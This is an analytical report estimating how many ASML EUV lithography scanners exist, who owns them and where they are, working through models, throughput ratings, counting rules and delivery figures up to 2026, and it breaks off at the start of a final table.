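# Counting the World's EUV Lithography Scanners: How Many Exist, Who Owns Them and Where They Are

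## What EUV scanners are and why they are counted

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner is a factory machine that prints the finest patterns on advanced computer chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes them. It sells them to a handful of chipmakers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States, and to a few research centres. Worldwide, 314 of the machines were running in 2026, according to an ASML list that the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 described in *ASML CEO富凯* (2026).

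### How the machines print a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. For each layer, the fab deposits a film of material, coats it with photoresist (a chemical that changes where light strikes it) and passes the wafer to a lithography machine. Light picks up the layer's pattern from a master plate, called the mask, and optics shrink the image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the resist. Each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, so the machine moves the wafer and exposes one field after another. ASML's standard speed test uses 96 exposures per wafer. The fab then develops the resist like a photograph, etches the pattern into the film below and starts on the next layer. Making a finished chip can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's annual report for 2025.

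How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

Here CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, and engineers can lower it only so far. ASML's standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and prints features of 13 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.32. The best machines of the older kind, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, work at 193 nm with an NA of 1.35. With the same k1 they would print features of about 45 nm, because their wavelength is fourteen times longer and their NA only four times larger. Fabs get DUV machines below 45 nm by lowering k1, but not close to 13 nm in a single exposure.

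ASML's newer EUV design raises the NA to 0.55. The formula then gives a resolution of just under 8 nm, consistent with the 8 nm listed in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. The industry calls the older design Low-NA and the newer one High-NA. ASML's Low-NA model names begin with NXE and its High-NA names with EXE.

A fab without EUV can still make small features by splitting one layer's pattern over several masks and exposing them one after another. This is slow, and each extra exposure raises the chance of a defect. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a "7 nm" chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV alone. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has nevertheless made 7 nm chips for Huawei this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, so a count of EUV scanners misses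 a small part of advanced chipmaking. Chips made with EUV also need DUV machines, which do most of the patterning steps even in TSMC's 3 nm process.

Nearly everything absorbs 13.5 nm light, including air and glass, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. No lamp or laser produces this light directly, so the source fires laser pulses at droplets of molten tin, about 0.03 mm wide, as they fly through the vacuum. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that is about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and emits EUV light. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project, gives a rate of 50,000 droplets a second; the latest commercial sources run at 60,000.

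For years the light source was the weak point. The first one delivered about one watt in 2010, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the company did not reach 250 watts until 2018. That was enough to process 125 wafers an hour and for chipmakers to begin volume production.

### Why only ASML sells them

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. American national laboratories did much of the work that followed, and Intel and its partners paid for it from 1997. VerWey's history emphasizes the role of politics. The US government would not let Intel's consortium license its results to Japanese lithography makers, but it let ASML join in 1999 in exchange for promises to build a factory in the United States and buy American components. In 2001 ASML bought SVG, the last American maker of lithography machines.

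That left the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon, which had their own programmes. Nikon announced two experimental EUV machines in 2007, for Intel and a Japanese joint venture, but never built a production model. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, apparently because of the cost. In 2001 suppliers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for a future EUV machine. By 2010 ASML's first pre-production model cost $120 million and was still far too slow for a factory. ASML also ran short of cash. In 2012 its three largest customers bailed the project out in return for shares, Intel with $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC with $1 billion each. ASML used its stronger position to buy Cymer, the Californian firm that was developing the light source. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

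A newcomer would have to repeat all this and also find the suppliers. ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of the machine in-house, and a single German firm, Zeiss, makes all of its optics. The monopoly makes scanners much easier to count, because every EUV scanner in volume production came from ASML, which reports its sales to shareholders every quarter.

### The machine as an object

A Low-NA scanner is about the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes. VerWey lists 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hose, which travel in 40 containers on 20 lorries and three cargo planes. High-NA machines are bulkier. Tom's Hardware, citing Intel, reports that the current model ships in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble on site. Intel gives its weight as 150 tonnes, less than the usual figure for the smaller Low-NA machine, presumably because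 the two figures do not include the same equipment. Some of the equipment stands outside the cleanroom. *EUVL into production* (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009) shows a layout for the first NXE model with the laser's amplifiers on the floor below.

Tom's Hardware puts the current Low-NA model at roughly $180 million and the High-NA model at about $380 million, but the Low-NA figure looks too low for recent sales. The same article reports 48 EUV machines and €11.6 billion of EUV revenue for 2025, or about €240 million per machine. ASML booked revenue on only four High-NA machines that year, and excluding them at their listed price still leaves some €230 million for each of the others. SK Hynix ordered around 30 machines for $7.9 billion, or over $260 million each, although that sum may include installation or service.

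Buyers also depend on ASML after delivery. ASML says that its support engineers in Chandler, Arizona, work around the clock in day and night shifts, that the local team solves about 95% of the problems, and that software monitors the machines for signs of trouble. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's argument that, given this support and the scanner's size, nobody could move one unnoticed, let alone run it. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument. The argument is also stronger for a running scanner than for one in storage, since a scanner in crates needs no servicing.

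### Models and rated speeds

ASML has shipped nine main EUV models since 2010. They differ a good deal in speed, so the same number of machines can do very different amounts of chipmaking. Speed is usually measured as the number of wafers a machine can expose in an hour, with one exposure per wafer, at a stated dose. The dose is the light energy that the resist needs, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²).

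| Model | NA | First shipped | Rated wafers per hour | At a dose of (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3100 | 0.25 | 2010 | 60 (design target) | 10 |
| NXE:3300B | 0.33 | 2013 | 125 (design target) | 15 |
| NXE:3350B | 0.33 | 2015 | – | – |
| NXE:3400B | 0.33 | 2017 | 125 | 20 |
| NXE:3400C | 0.33 | 2019 | 170, or 135 | 20, or 30 |
| NXE:3600D | 0.33 | 2021 | 160 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E | 0.33 | 2024 | 220 | 30 |
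| EXE:5000 | 0.55 | 2023 | 110 | 50 |
| EXE:5200B | 0.55 | 2025 | 175 | 50 |

The top two ratings come from the 2009 plans of Stoeldraijer and colleagues, and the machines fell well short of them. According to WikiChip, a chip reference site, the NXE:3100 processed at most 10 wafers an hour and the NXE:3300B at most 50, even after an upgrade to its light source. WikiChip also lists only seven NXE:3350Bs shipped in 2015 and 2016, so the lack of a comparable rating for that model hardly affects an estimate of capacity.

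The ratings are more trustworthy from the NXE:3400B onwards, but they depend on the exposure dose. ASML rates the NXE:3400C at 170 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm². Those rates equal 21.2 and 26.7 seconds a wafer, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds. If exposure time rises in proportion to dose, exposure takes about 11 of the 21.2 seconds and handling takes the rest, and the same machine would process about 95 wafers an hour at 50 mJ/cm². The High-NA ratings assume 50 mJ/cm², so they are not directly comparable with those of the later Low-NA models. High-NA optics also cover only half the usual field in one exposure. When a chip needs two half-fields stitched together, the EXE:5200B slows from 175 wafers an hour to 135.

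*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, gives the NXE:3400B's throughput as 112 wafers an hour, evidently at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². At that dose, an NXE:3800E processes nearly twice as many wafers an hour.

Ratings also change after a machine leaves the factory. The first NXE:3800Es were rated at 195 wafers an hour when they arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, and ASML has since been upgrading them to 220 in customers' fabs. In an interview in ASML (2025), Christophe Fouquet, its chief executive, gives a figure of 230 for the model, so the company's own figures for its best-selling machine vary by a few per cent.

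No fab runs a scanner at its rated speed all day. Maas and colleagues report that one NXE:3600D averaged over 2,900 wafers a day for a week in 2022, a record at the time. That is about three quarters of the 3,840 wafers a day it would have exposed at its rated 160 an hour.

### What a census has to find out

A count of EUV scanners should establish how many exist, who owns them, where they are and what state they are in. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. For example, knowing that Intel owns a scanner is not enough to locate it, since Maas and colleagues list Intel EUV fabs that were open or announced in 2023 in Oregon, Arizona, Ohio, Ireland, Israel and Germany. State matters because a scanner may spend months in crates or half assembled before it prints anything, and may later get a faster light source or be permanently retired. Because the machines are indoors,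 satellite pictures can show a fab but not how many scanners are in it, so outsiders have to work mostly from company accounts, announcements and leaks.

Investors want a count of EUV scanners because the supply of scanners limits how fast chipmakers can expand. Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand for ASML's machines would probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. Export-control officials want a count because no EUV scanner may be sent to China. In June 2026 it emerged that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML that one might be operating there. ASML flatly denied this, and Washington has published no evidence for it. Researchers who propose international limits on advanced chipmaking also want a count, because such an agreement would need to start from a list of existing machines.

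## Deciding which machines to count

An EUV scanner takes roughly eight months to a year to go from the start of assembly in the Netherlands to its first wafer in a customer's fab. During that time, some public figures include it and others don't, so two people counting the same fleet in good faith can differ by dozens of machines. They first have to agree on when to add a machine to the count and when to remove it.

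| Stage | Time it takes | Public figure that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing in Veldhoven | 22 weeks until recently, falling towards 15 or 16 | None |
| Transport | About two weeks | Shipments, when ASML gives them |
| Reassembly, up to the first exposure | Three to six months | None, unless the owner announces it |
| Acceptance by the customer | About five months after shipment in one High-NA case | Recognised sales, if ASML shipped the machine early |
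| Upgrade | Not published | Service and upgrade revenue |
| Move to another fab | Not published, probably similar to a first installation | Service revenue |
| Resale | Not published | "Used systems" sold, all lithography types together |
| Retirement | Decades after installation for older types | No regular figure |

### From Veldhoven to the fab

ASML assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines in Veldhoven and usually ships them straight to the customer, according to its tax report for 2025. The build times in the table run from the start of production in the clean room to shipping. They come from Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, as reported in The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Dassen hopes to save the six or seven weeks partly by testing less.

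The best-documented delivery is of the first High-NA scanner, an EXE:5000 for Intel. ASML announced on 21 December 2023 that it had shipped the machine, and two weeks later Intel reported that the major components had reached Oregon, according to AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* (2023). Intel finished assembling it at its D1X fab in April 2024 and started calibration. Tom's Hardware put the whole installation at six months. ASML had apparently never assembled the complete scanner in Veldhoven, because it tested the modules separately and sent them directly to Oregon.

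Low-NA machines can be set up faster. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, took delivery of its first scanner in December 2024 and completed an exposure on 1 April 2025, according to a company release reprinted by Design & Reuse. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, called this unprecedented anywhere in the world, according to TrendForce. He had an interest in promoting the company, but his remark suggests that most fabs take longer than three months.

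ASML expects to ship about 65 Low-NA scanners in 2026. If installation takes three to six months, between 16 and 32 of them will be in crates or partly assembled at any one time. Total shipments therefore overstate the number of running scanners by about that many, plus any that have been retired.

### Fast shipments

ASML normally tests a scanner in Veldhoven and again at the fab. The slides by Maas and colleagues include results from both tests for the NXE:3600D. The second test presumably repeats part of the first, because ASML takes the machine apart in between. When customers are short of capacity, ASML can therefore skip some of the factory testing and do the final tests at the customer's site, which it calls a fast shipment.

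Shipping a machine without the full factory tests gives the customer a working machine up to a month sooner, according to Optics & Photonics News' *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*. But the customer can't formally accept the machine until it passes tests at the fab, and ASML recognises the revenue only then.

ASML used fast shipments heavily in 2022, when parts shortages delayed the start of assembly. In July, ASML (2022) raised its forecast of revenue delayed until 2023, across all types of machine, from about €1 billion to about €2.8 billion. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, reported that ASML planned to ship 55 EUV scanners in 2022 and to recognise revenue from 40 of them that year and from the other 15 later. Adding 2022 shipments to recognised sales for 2023 would count most or all of those 15 machines twice.

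New models can also ship before ASML recognises the revenue from them. In 2012 ASML planned to ship its first production EUV scanners in the second half of the year but not to recognise the revenue until early 2013, according to *ASML delays EUV tool revenue recognition* (2012).

A census should count shipments rather than recognised sales, because a scanner exists whether or not the customer has accepted it. Recognised sales are still a useful check, since ASML publishes them more regularly and the two series should roughly agree over several years. The gap between them could widen again if the shorter factory tests of 2026 mean that more scanners receive final acceptance at the customer's site.

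### Upgrades and moves

Upgrades add capacity without adding machines. Upgrading 100 NXE:3800Es from their original 195 wafers an hour to the 230 given in ASML's *Strategic report* adds 3,500 wafers an hour, about as much as 15 new machines. The 2023 roadmap of Maas and colleagues also includes productivity packages for older models, rated at 137, 145 and 160 wafers an hour, compared with 112 for an NXE:3400B and 135 for an NXE:3400C.

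Upgrades also make it unreliable to estimate the number of machines by dividing ASML's revenue from EUV system sales by the price of a machine. In 2025, upgrades of the NXE:3800E moved a substantial part of EUV revenue from system sales to the "installed base" line, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Dividing that year's system sales by the price would therefore have given too low a count.

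Moves between fabs are harder to track. ASML's annual report for 2025 places relocation under service and field option sales, so a scanner's move from one country to another doesn't appear in the unit figures. But customers need ASML's help to dismantle and reinstall a scanner, according to an internal ASML presentation that Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026) describes second-hand. ASML should therefore know about every move.

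### Has anyone resold an EUV scanner?

In 2025 ASML sold 300 new and 27 refurbished lithography systems, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML does not say how many of the 27, if any, were EUV scanners. The 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems it recognised that year add up to 327, the same total as the new and refurbished machines combined, so the 48 could include a used scanner that ASML had already counted when it was new.

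Judging by the prices, this probably hasn't happened often. ASML attributes 2% of its 2025 turnover of €32.7 billion to reselling systems that customers had used before. That is about €650 million, or an average of €24 million for each of the 27 machines (€18 million to €30 million, allowing for rounding). A new Low-NA scanner costs almost ten times as much. The 27 could still include one or two cheap EUV machines, but ASML's *Refurbished systems* lists only the PAS 5500, a model from 1991, and early machines of the XT and NXT series, all of which predate EUV production.

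The only trace of a used EUV scanner for sale is a listing on Moov, an online marketplace for chipmaking equipment. The listing, *ASML TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, is marked as verified and describes the machine as used, but it gives no serial number, location, year or photograph, and the operational status is "unknown". Moov's general page for the model shows no active listings. This is weak evidence that a machine was for sale, and it doesn't show that anybody bought it. A census can assume no resales for now. If one comes to light, the census should keep the scanner's existing entry and change the owner.

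### Rules for the border cases

The simplest way to handle most doubtful machines is to list every EUV scanner that ASML has ever shipped, never delete one, and record its state: in assembly, installed, idle or retired. The installed base is then the number of installed and idle machines. This turns most arguments over whether a machine counts into arguments over its state, which is easier to settle and to correct later.

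The list should start with the NXE:3100 of 2010. ASML had already built two demonstration tools, which went in 2006 to imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, and to the Albany NanoTech complex in New York State. Leaving them out is somewhat arbitrary because they were real EUV scanners, but ASML built them to prove the technique, and including them would add only two to the total. The NXE:3100s were too slow for production, so the census should list them as retired unless someone shows that one still runs, though this could miss a machine that survives in a laboratory. ASML has sometimes started its count with much later models. Maas and colleagues give 190 NXE systems shipped by March 2023, but their chart shows that this number covers only the NXE:3400 and NXE:3600 models.

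Machines at ASML's own sites should be listed separately. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that one EXE:5000 stands in a laboratory in Veldhoven that ASML runs jointly with imec. It prints wafers, so it belongs in a count of all existing machines, but not in a total of customers' machines. Outsiders do not know how many others ASML keeps for development, and if ASML later sold one, it would be counted twice. Scanners still in production should not be counted until they ship, even if a customer has paid for them. This rule excludes the scanner that China's SMIC bought, which Tom's Hardware reports is still in the Netherlands. An arms-control inspector might object that a finished scanner in storage is only weeks from delivery and should be counted too.

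Research machines should count like any others, because they can become production machines without moving. In February 2026, van Gerven (2026), in *ASML’s high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*, still expected chipmakers to need two or three years to bring High-NA into volume production. By July, Intel was using it in Oregon for some layers of processors that it sells, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). However, a unit count makes research machines look as productive as the rest. By the end of 2025, customers had exposed a little over 400,000 wafers on all High-NA scanners combined, whereas in 2022 alone, 51 Low-NA scanners each exposed more than half a million. An estimate of capacity therefore has to treat research and production machines separately.

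A scanner still in assembly should be listed but not counted in the installed base. Hess (2026), in *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research*, reported in July that parts of a High-NA machine had arrived at Albany, which is enough to list it as "in assembly". The entry should change to "installed" at the first exposure on site, because the customer's formal acceptance comes later and seldom becomes public. Most chipmakers do not announce first exposures either. When they don't, the census can assume that first exposure comes six months after shipment, although this will be too long for some Low-NA machines.

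Idle machines stay in the installed base, since their owners can usually restart them. Short stops should not change a machine's recorded state either. The world's High-NA scanners were available for use only 84% of the time in July 2026 (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*), but that is no reason to remove a sixth of them from the count. It is less clear whether to count a machine that has stood unused for years, but an outsider is unlikely to notice one.

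A scanner should count as retired only if its owner or ASML has permanently taken it out of use. ASML's 2026 presentation reports 26 such machines. Some of their parts may still be in use, because ASML buys back outdated models and puts their modules into newer ones. The census should therefore track whole machines by serial number rather than parts. ASML's annual report assumes that 33% of the lithography machines of all types that the company no longer services are still running. Applying that share to EUV scanners would make little sense because they depend so heavily on ASML's support.

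A field upgrade should change the machine's rated speed and the date of the entry but never add a unit. This rule has the biggest drawback of them all, because a pure unit count will increasingly understate the growth of chipmaking capacity. ASML plans to build 30% more Low-NA scanners in 2027, and Dassen expects those machines to add about 45% more wafer capacity than the ones shipped in 2026, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The average new machine would be about 12% faster, and upgrades to older scanners would add further capacity.

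### A record for one machine

Rapidus's first scanner is a good example because the company has announced both its arrival and its first exposure. Rapidus (2024) also named the fab and the model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Serial number | Not public; provisional number JP-001 |
| Model | NXE:3800E |
| Owner | Rapidus |
| Site | IIM-1 fab, Chitose, Hokkaido, Japan |
| State | Installed |
| Date | Delivered December 2024; first exposure 1 April 2025; last confirmed July 2025 |
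| Source | Rapidus's announcements of December 2024 and July 2025 |
| Confidence | High for model, site and dates; medium for owner |

"High" means that the owner or ASML has announced the fact for this particular machine. "Medium" means that the fact comes from a credible report or a natural reading of an announcement. For example, Rapidus evidently operates the scanner, but an announcement of delivery does not prove that Rapidus legally owns it. "Low" would mean that the fact was calculated from other information, such as a fab's output.

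The missing serial number doesn't matter while Rapidus has only one scanner. But the company plans to install ten, according to TrendForce, and once it has a second NXE:3800E, an outsider can no longer tell which of the two is JP-001. If one of them later leaves Chitose, the census can still give the right number of machines there, but it can't identify the one that left.

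## Adding up ASML's deliveries year by year

ASML had sold about 380 EUV scanners by the end of September 2026. No public document gives that total, so an outsider has to work it out from two series of figures. The first is quarterly shipments, which covers only the newer Low-NA models, leaving out a few early ones, and ends in March 2023. The second is recognised sales, which counts machines whose revenue ASML has booked and runs to the present. Fifteen machines were shipped in one year and recognised as sales in another.

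The table follows the rule of never deleting a machine, so its totals include scanners that have since been retired.

| Period | Shipped | Recognised | Total shipped | Total recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | about 21 | about 21 (assumed) | 21 | 21 |
| 2017–2018 | 27 | 27 (assumed) | 48 | 48 |
| 2019 | 26 | 26 | 74 | 74 |
| 2020 | 32 | 31 | 106 | 105 |
| 2021 | 42 | 42 | 148 | 147 |
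| 2022 | 54 | 40 | 202 | 187 |
| 2023 | 9 by March | 53 | – | 240 |
| 2024 | – | 44 | – | 284 |
| 2025 | – | 48 | – | 332 |
| January–June 2026 | – | 32 | – | 364 |
| July–September 2026 | – | 17 | – | 381 |

The first two rows assume that ASML had booked the revenue from every machine it shipped before 2019. The figure of 21 early machines is an estimate. The rest of the table comes from ASML's figures, except for the latest quarter, which comes from a press report.

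### Shipments up to March 2023

The shipment column is based on one chart in the 2023 conference slides of Maas and colleagues. The chart shows the cumulative number of NXE:3400B, NXE:3400C and NXE:3600D scanners shipped by the end of each quarter, starting from 27 at the end of 2018. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the shipments per quarter.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
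| 2019 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 26 |
| 2020 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 32 |
| 2021 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 42 |
| 2022 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 18 | 54 |
| 2023 | 9 | – | – | – | – |

Two other sources agree with the chart. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, a summary of the company's 2019 results, also gives 26 EUV systems shipped that year, nine of them NXE:3400Cs. The summary counts all EUV models, while the chart counts only the newer ones, so ASML evidently shipped no older models in 2019. For 2020, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Places Massive EUV Tools Order to Boost Capacity* (2020) reports 23 scanners shipped in the first three quarters, matching the chart's total (2 + 7 + 14).

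The first quarter was the weakest in each of the four full years. Multiplying it by four would have given eight machines for 2020, when ASML shipped 32, and 36 for 2022, when it shipped 54. The nine machines shipped in early 2023 are therefore a poor basis for estimating the rest of that year's shipments, and from that point the count has to rely on recognised sales.

### Recognised sales since 2019

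ASML recognised revenue on 26 EUV systems in 2019, 31 in 2020, 42 in 2021, 40 in 2022 and 53 in 2023, according to its annual reports. ASML reports 44 for 2024 (42 Low-NA and two High-NA) and 48 for 2025 (44 Low-NA and four High-NA).

ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists 29 Low-NA and three High-NA machines for the first half of 2026. It is a better source than the quarterly press releases because a note to the accounts gives units and revenue for each type of machine. The note's total of 274 units includes 104 measuring and inspection machines. The other 170 are 138 DUV scanners and the 32 EUV scanners, and ASML gives the same total for all lithography systems elsewhere.

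Seventeen of the 170 were used machines, which brought in just under €16 million each, against €231 million for a new Low-NA machine. As in 2025, the used machines are therefore unlikely to include EUV scanners, so it is reasonable to treat all 32 EUV scanners as new.

By June 2026 ASML had recognised revenue from nine High-NA machines. The number at customers' sites may be slightly higher, since buyers have taken months to accept some of them. The High-NA scanner in the laboratory that ASML runs with imec is in neither column unless ASML has sold it.

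### Machines older than the NXE:3400

Before the NXE:3400B, ASML shipped three slower models: the NXE:3100, the NXE:3300B and the NXE:3350B. The chart leaves all three out.

The NXE:3350B is the easiest model to count. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2020 that ASML had sold 83 commercial EUV machines from the start of 2015 to the third quarter of 2020, counting the NXE:3350B, NXE:3400B and NXE:3400C. The chart shows 76 for the same date without the NXE:3350B, which leaves seven NXE:3350Bs. WikiChip also lists seven, but both numbers may come from the same ASML statements, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

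The other two models, the NXE:3100 and NXE:3300B, are harder to count. Both were too slow for volume production, and chipmakers and research centres bought them to learn the technique. If five to seven buyers each took one or two of each model, ASML would have shipped between 10 and 28, but the top of that range is unlikely because the machines cost over $100 million each and could not earn that money back. The table assumes 14, with about six NXE:3100s and eight NXE:3300Bs, and a range of 10 to 20 seems wide enough. Adding the seven NXE:3350Bs gives a total of 21 early machines, with a range of 17 to 27.

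An error of about five in the count of early machines changes the total by less than 2%. It changes an estimate of chipmaking capacity by much less, because those machines were slow and most have probably stopped running. A register of individual machines would still need a more accurate count, since it has to account for each one.

### Counting no machine twice

The obvious way to fill the gap after 2022 is to take the 181 newer machines that ASML had shipped by the end of that year and add the recognised sales of the following three years:

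181 + 53 + 44 + 48 = 326

This is too high. Because of the fast shipments of 2022, some of the 53 machines recognised in 2023 had left the factory the year before, and they are already among the 181. The correct sum is

machines sold by the end of 2025 = S + R − U

where S is the number shipped by the end of 2022, R is the number recognised from 2023 to 2025, and U is the number that ASML had shipped but not yet recognised at the end of 2022.

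We can work out U from the two columns. From 2019 to 2022 ASML shipped 26 + 32 + 42 + 54 = 154 machines and recognised revenue on 26 + 31 + 42 + 40 = 139, a difference of 15. One of the 15 comes from 2020 and the other 14 from 2022. (The 2020 machine was probably accepted in 2021, which would have pushed a 2021 machine into 2022, and so on.) The total matches the 15 late acceptances in Counterpoint Research's report of ASML's plan for 2022.

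The corrected total is 326 − 15 = 311, and the 21 early machines bring it to 332. As expected, recognised sales for the whole period also total 311, with 27 machines before 2019 and 284 from 2019 to 2025.

A bigger mistake is easy to make with the same slides. They end with a cumulative figure of 190 for March 2023, and someone who wants the latest number might add all of 2023's recognised sales to that and get 335. That is 24 too many, because it also counts the nine machines from early 2023 twice.

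The late acceptances also distort the trend. Recognised sales rose from 40 in 2022 to 53 in 2023 and fell to 44 the next year, but deliveries may well have fallen between 2022 and 2023. If customers accepted all 15 waiting machines in 2023, only 38 of the 53 machines recognised that year also shipped that year. ASML must have shipped some others in 2023 that customers accepted later, so 38 is a minimum for that year's deliveries.

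The end of the series needs a similar correction, but its size is unknown. The table certainly misses some machines that had shipped by December 2025 but had not been recognised. There were probably fewer of these than in 2022, because ASML relied unusually heavily on early shipments in 2022. The backlog of Low-NA machines may not have grown in 2025. In *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, described shipments of about 65 machines in 2026 as an increase of more than 50% on the year before. That implies ASML shipped about 43 or fewer in 2025, when it recognised 44 Low-NA machines.

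ASML had shipped between 328 and 353 scanners by the end of 2025, assuming that 0 to 15 machines were awaiting acceptance and that there were 17 to 27 early models. The lower limit could fall by one or two if customers accepted a few of the 2018 machines only in 2019, because the table would then count those twice as well. The range is therefore roughly 325 to 355. The same allowances give about 375 to 400 for the end of September 2026. ASML's own 2026 list includes 340 machines, 314 running and 26 retired, which falls between the table's totals for December 2025 and June 2026.

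### Deliveries in 2026

ASML does not say in its quarterly investor calls how many Low-NA machines it has sold, but it gives enough information to work out the number. In April, ASML (2026) reported first-quarter EUV sales of just over €4.1 billion, including two High-NA systems. In July, ASML (2026) reported second-quarter EUV sales of €3.8 billion, including one High-NA system.

In its interim report, ASML booked €1,188.9 million for three High-NA machines in the first half, or €396 million each, and €6,708.5 million for 29 Low-NA machines, or €231 million each. Subtracting High-NA revenue from first-quarter EUV revenue leaves about €3.3 billion, enough for 14.3 Low-NA machines at that average price. The same calculation for the second quarter leaves €3.4 billion, or 14.7 machines. ASML therefore sold about 14 Low-NA machines in the first quarter and 15 in the second. Adding two High-NA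 machines in the first quarter and one in the second brings the total to about 16 EUV scanners per quarter.

This method works because the average price has hardly changed. It was €233 million in the first half of 2025, and dividing revenue from the first half of 2026 by that price gives 28.8 machines, against the actual 29. The method fails over longer periods. Four EUV scanners in ASML's order book in October 2020 were worth €595 million, or about €149 million each, so applying that price to 2026 revenue would give a count more than 50% too high.

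*Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware news site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter, without separating Low-NA from High-NA. The number is plausible because it brings sales for the first nine months to 49, leaving the rest of the year's total to the fourth quarter, and ASML always expected the second half to be much stronger.

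In April ASML planned to build at least 60 Low-NA systems in 2026, and in July it raised the figure to around 65. Even if all 17 machines sold in the third quarter were Low-NA, the company had sold 46 by the end of September and would need at least 19 more in the last quarter to reach 65. That is more than the 18 it shipped in the last quarter of 2022, the highest quarterly figure in the slides. Sales for the second half would then total 36 Low-NA machines, compared with 20 recognised in the second half of 2025.

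ASML's revenue forecast suggests it expects to get there. In October Roger Dassen, the finance chief, still forecast growth of more than 45% in EUV sales for the year. On 2025 sales of €11.6 billion, that means at least €16.8 billion. The first half brought in €7.9 billion, and 17 Low-NA machines in the third quarter would add €3.9 billion, which leaves about €5 billion for the fourth. Nineteen Low-NA machines and one or two High-NA machines would bring in about that much.

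However, the 65 are shipments, while the 46 are recognised sales. ASML could ship 65 machines by December and recognise fewer if customers test some of them on site and accept them in 2027, so a low sales figure in January 2027 would not prove that ASML had missed its target. Adding 65 Low-NA machines, the three High-NA machines from the first half and perhaps a few more would bring the running total to 400 or slightly more by the end of 2026.

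### Plans for 2027 and 2028

In April, ASML expected to be able to build at least 80 Low-NA systems in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) was planning to add 30% to its 2026 capacity of around 65, for a total of 84 or 85 systems. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an interpretation of the guidance that also gives 85. ASML was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028, which would mean about 110 machines that year.

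Customers want more than that. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that they keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need. Fouquet said in October that two increases of 30% would not be enough and that ASML was looking for ways to go further, especially from 2028. HardverFokusz.hu reported this as meaning that the expansion will exceed 30%, but Fouquet was more cautious and gave no new number for 2027.

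ASML's forecasts for the current year have been more reliable than its longer-range plans. It originally planned to ship 35 EUV systems in 2020 and shipped 32, and it planned 55 for 2022 and shipped 54. In 2023, Maas and colleagues wrote that ASML planned to ship 90 Low-NA systems a year by 2025–2026. ASML recognised revenue on 44 in 2025, about half the planned number, and expects to ship about 65 in 2026, more than a quarter below the plan.

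The figure for 2027 is more reliable than the old target of 90 because ASML said in July that orders for that year already covered almost all of its Low-NA capacity. The main remaining risks are parts shortages and delays in hiring and training enough people to build and install the machines. If ASML delivers 80 to 85 Low-NA scanners and a handful of High-NA ones in 2027, its total would reach roughly 480 to 495 by the end of that year. ASML has received many orders for 2028 but has not committed to a capacity, so 110 is better treated as a scenario than a forecast.

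At the planned rate of 85 machines a year, a census six months out of date would miss about 40 scanners, which is more than the whole range of error in the historical count.

### What ASML publishes

ASML's quarterly press releases alone are not enough to build this table, because the figures it needs are spread over several documents. In its release for the first quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) reports 67 new and 12 used lithography systems but not how many were EUV systems. The second-quarter release lists 86 new and 5 used, again without an EUV count.

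| Document | Published | Information on EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
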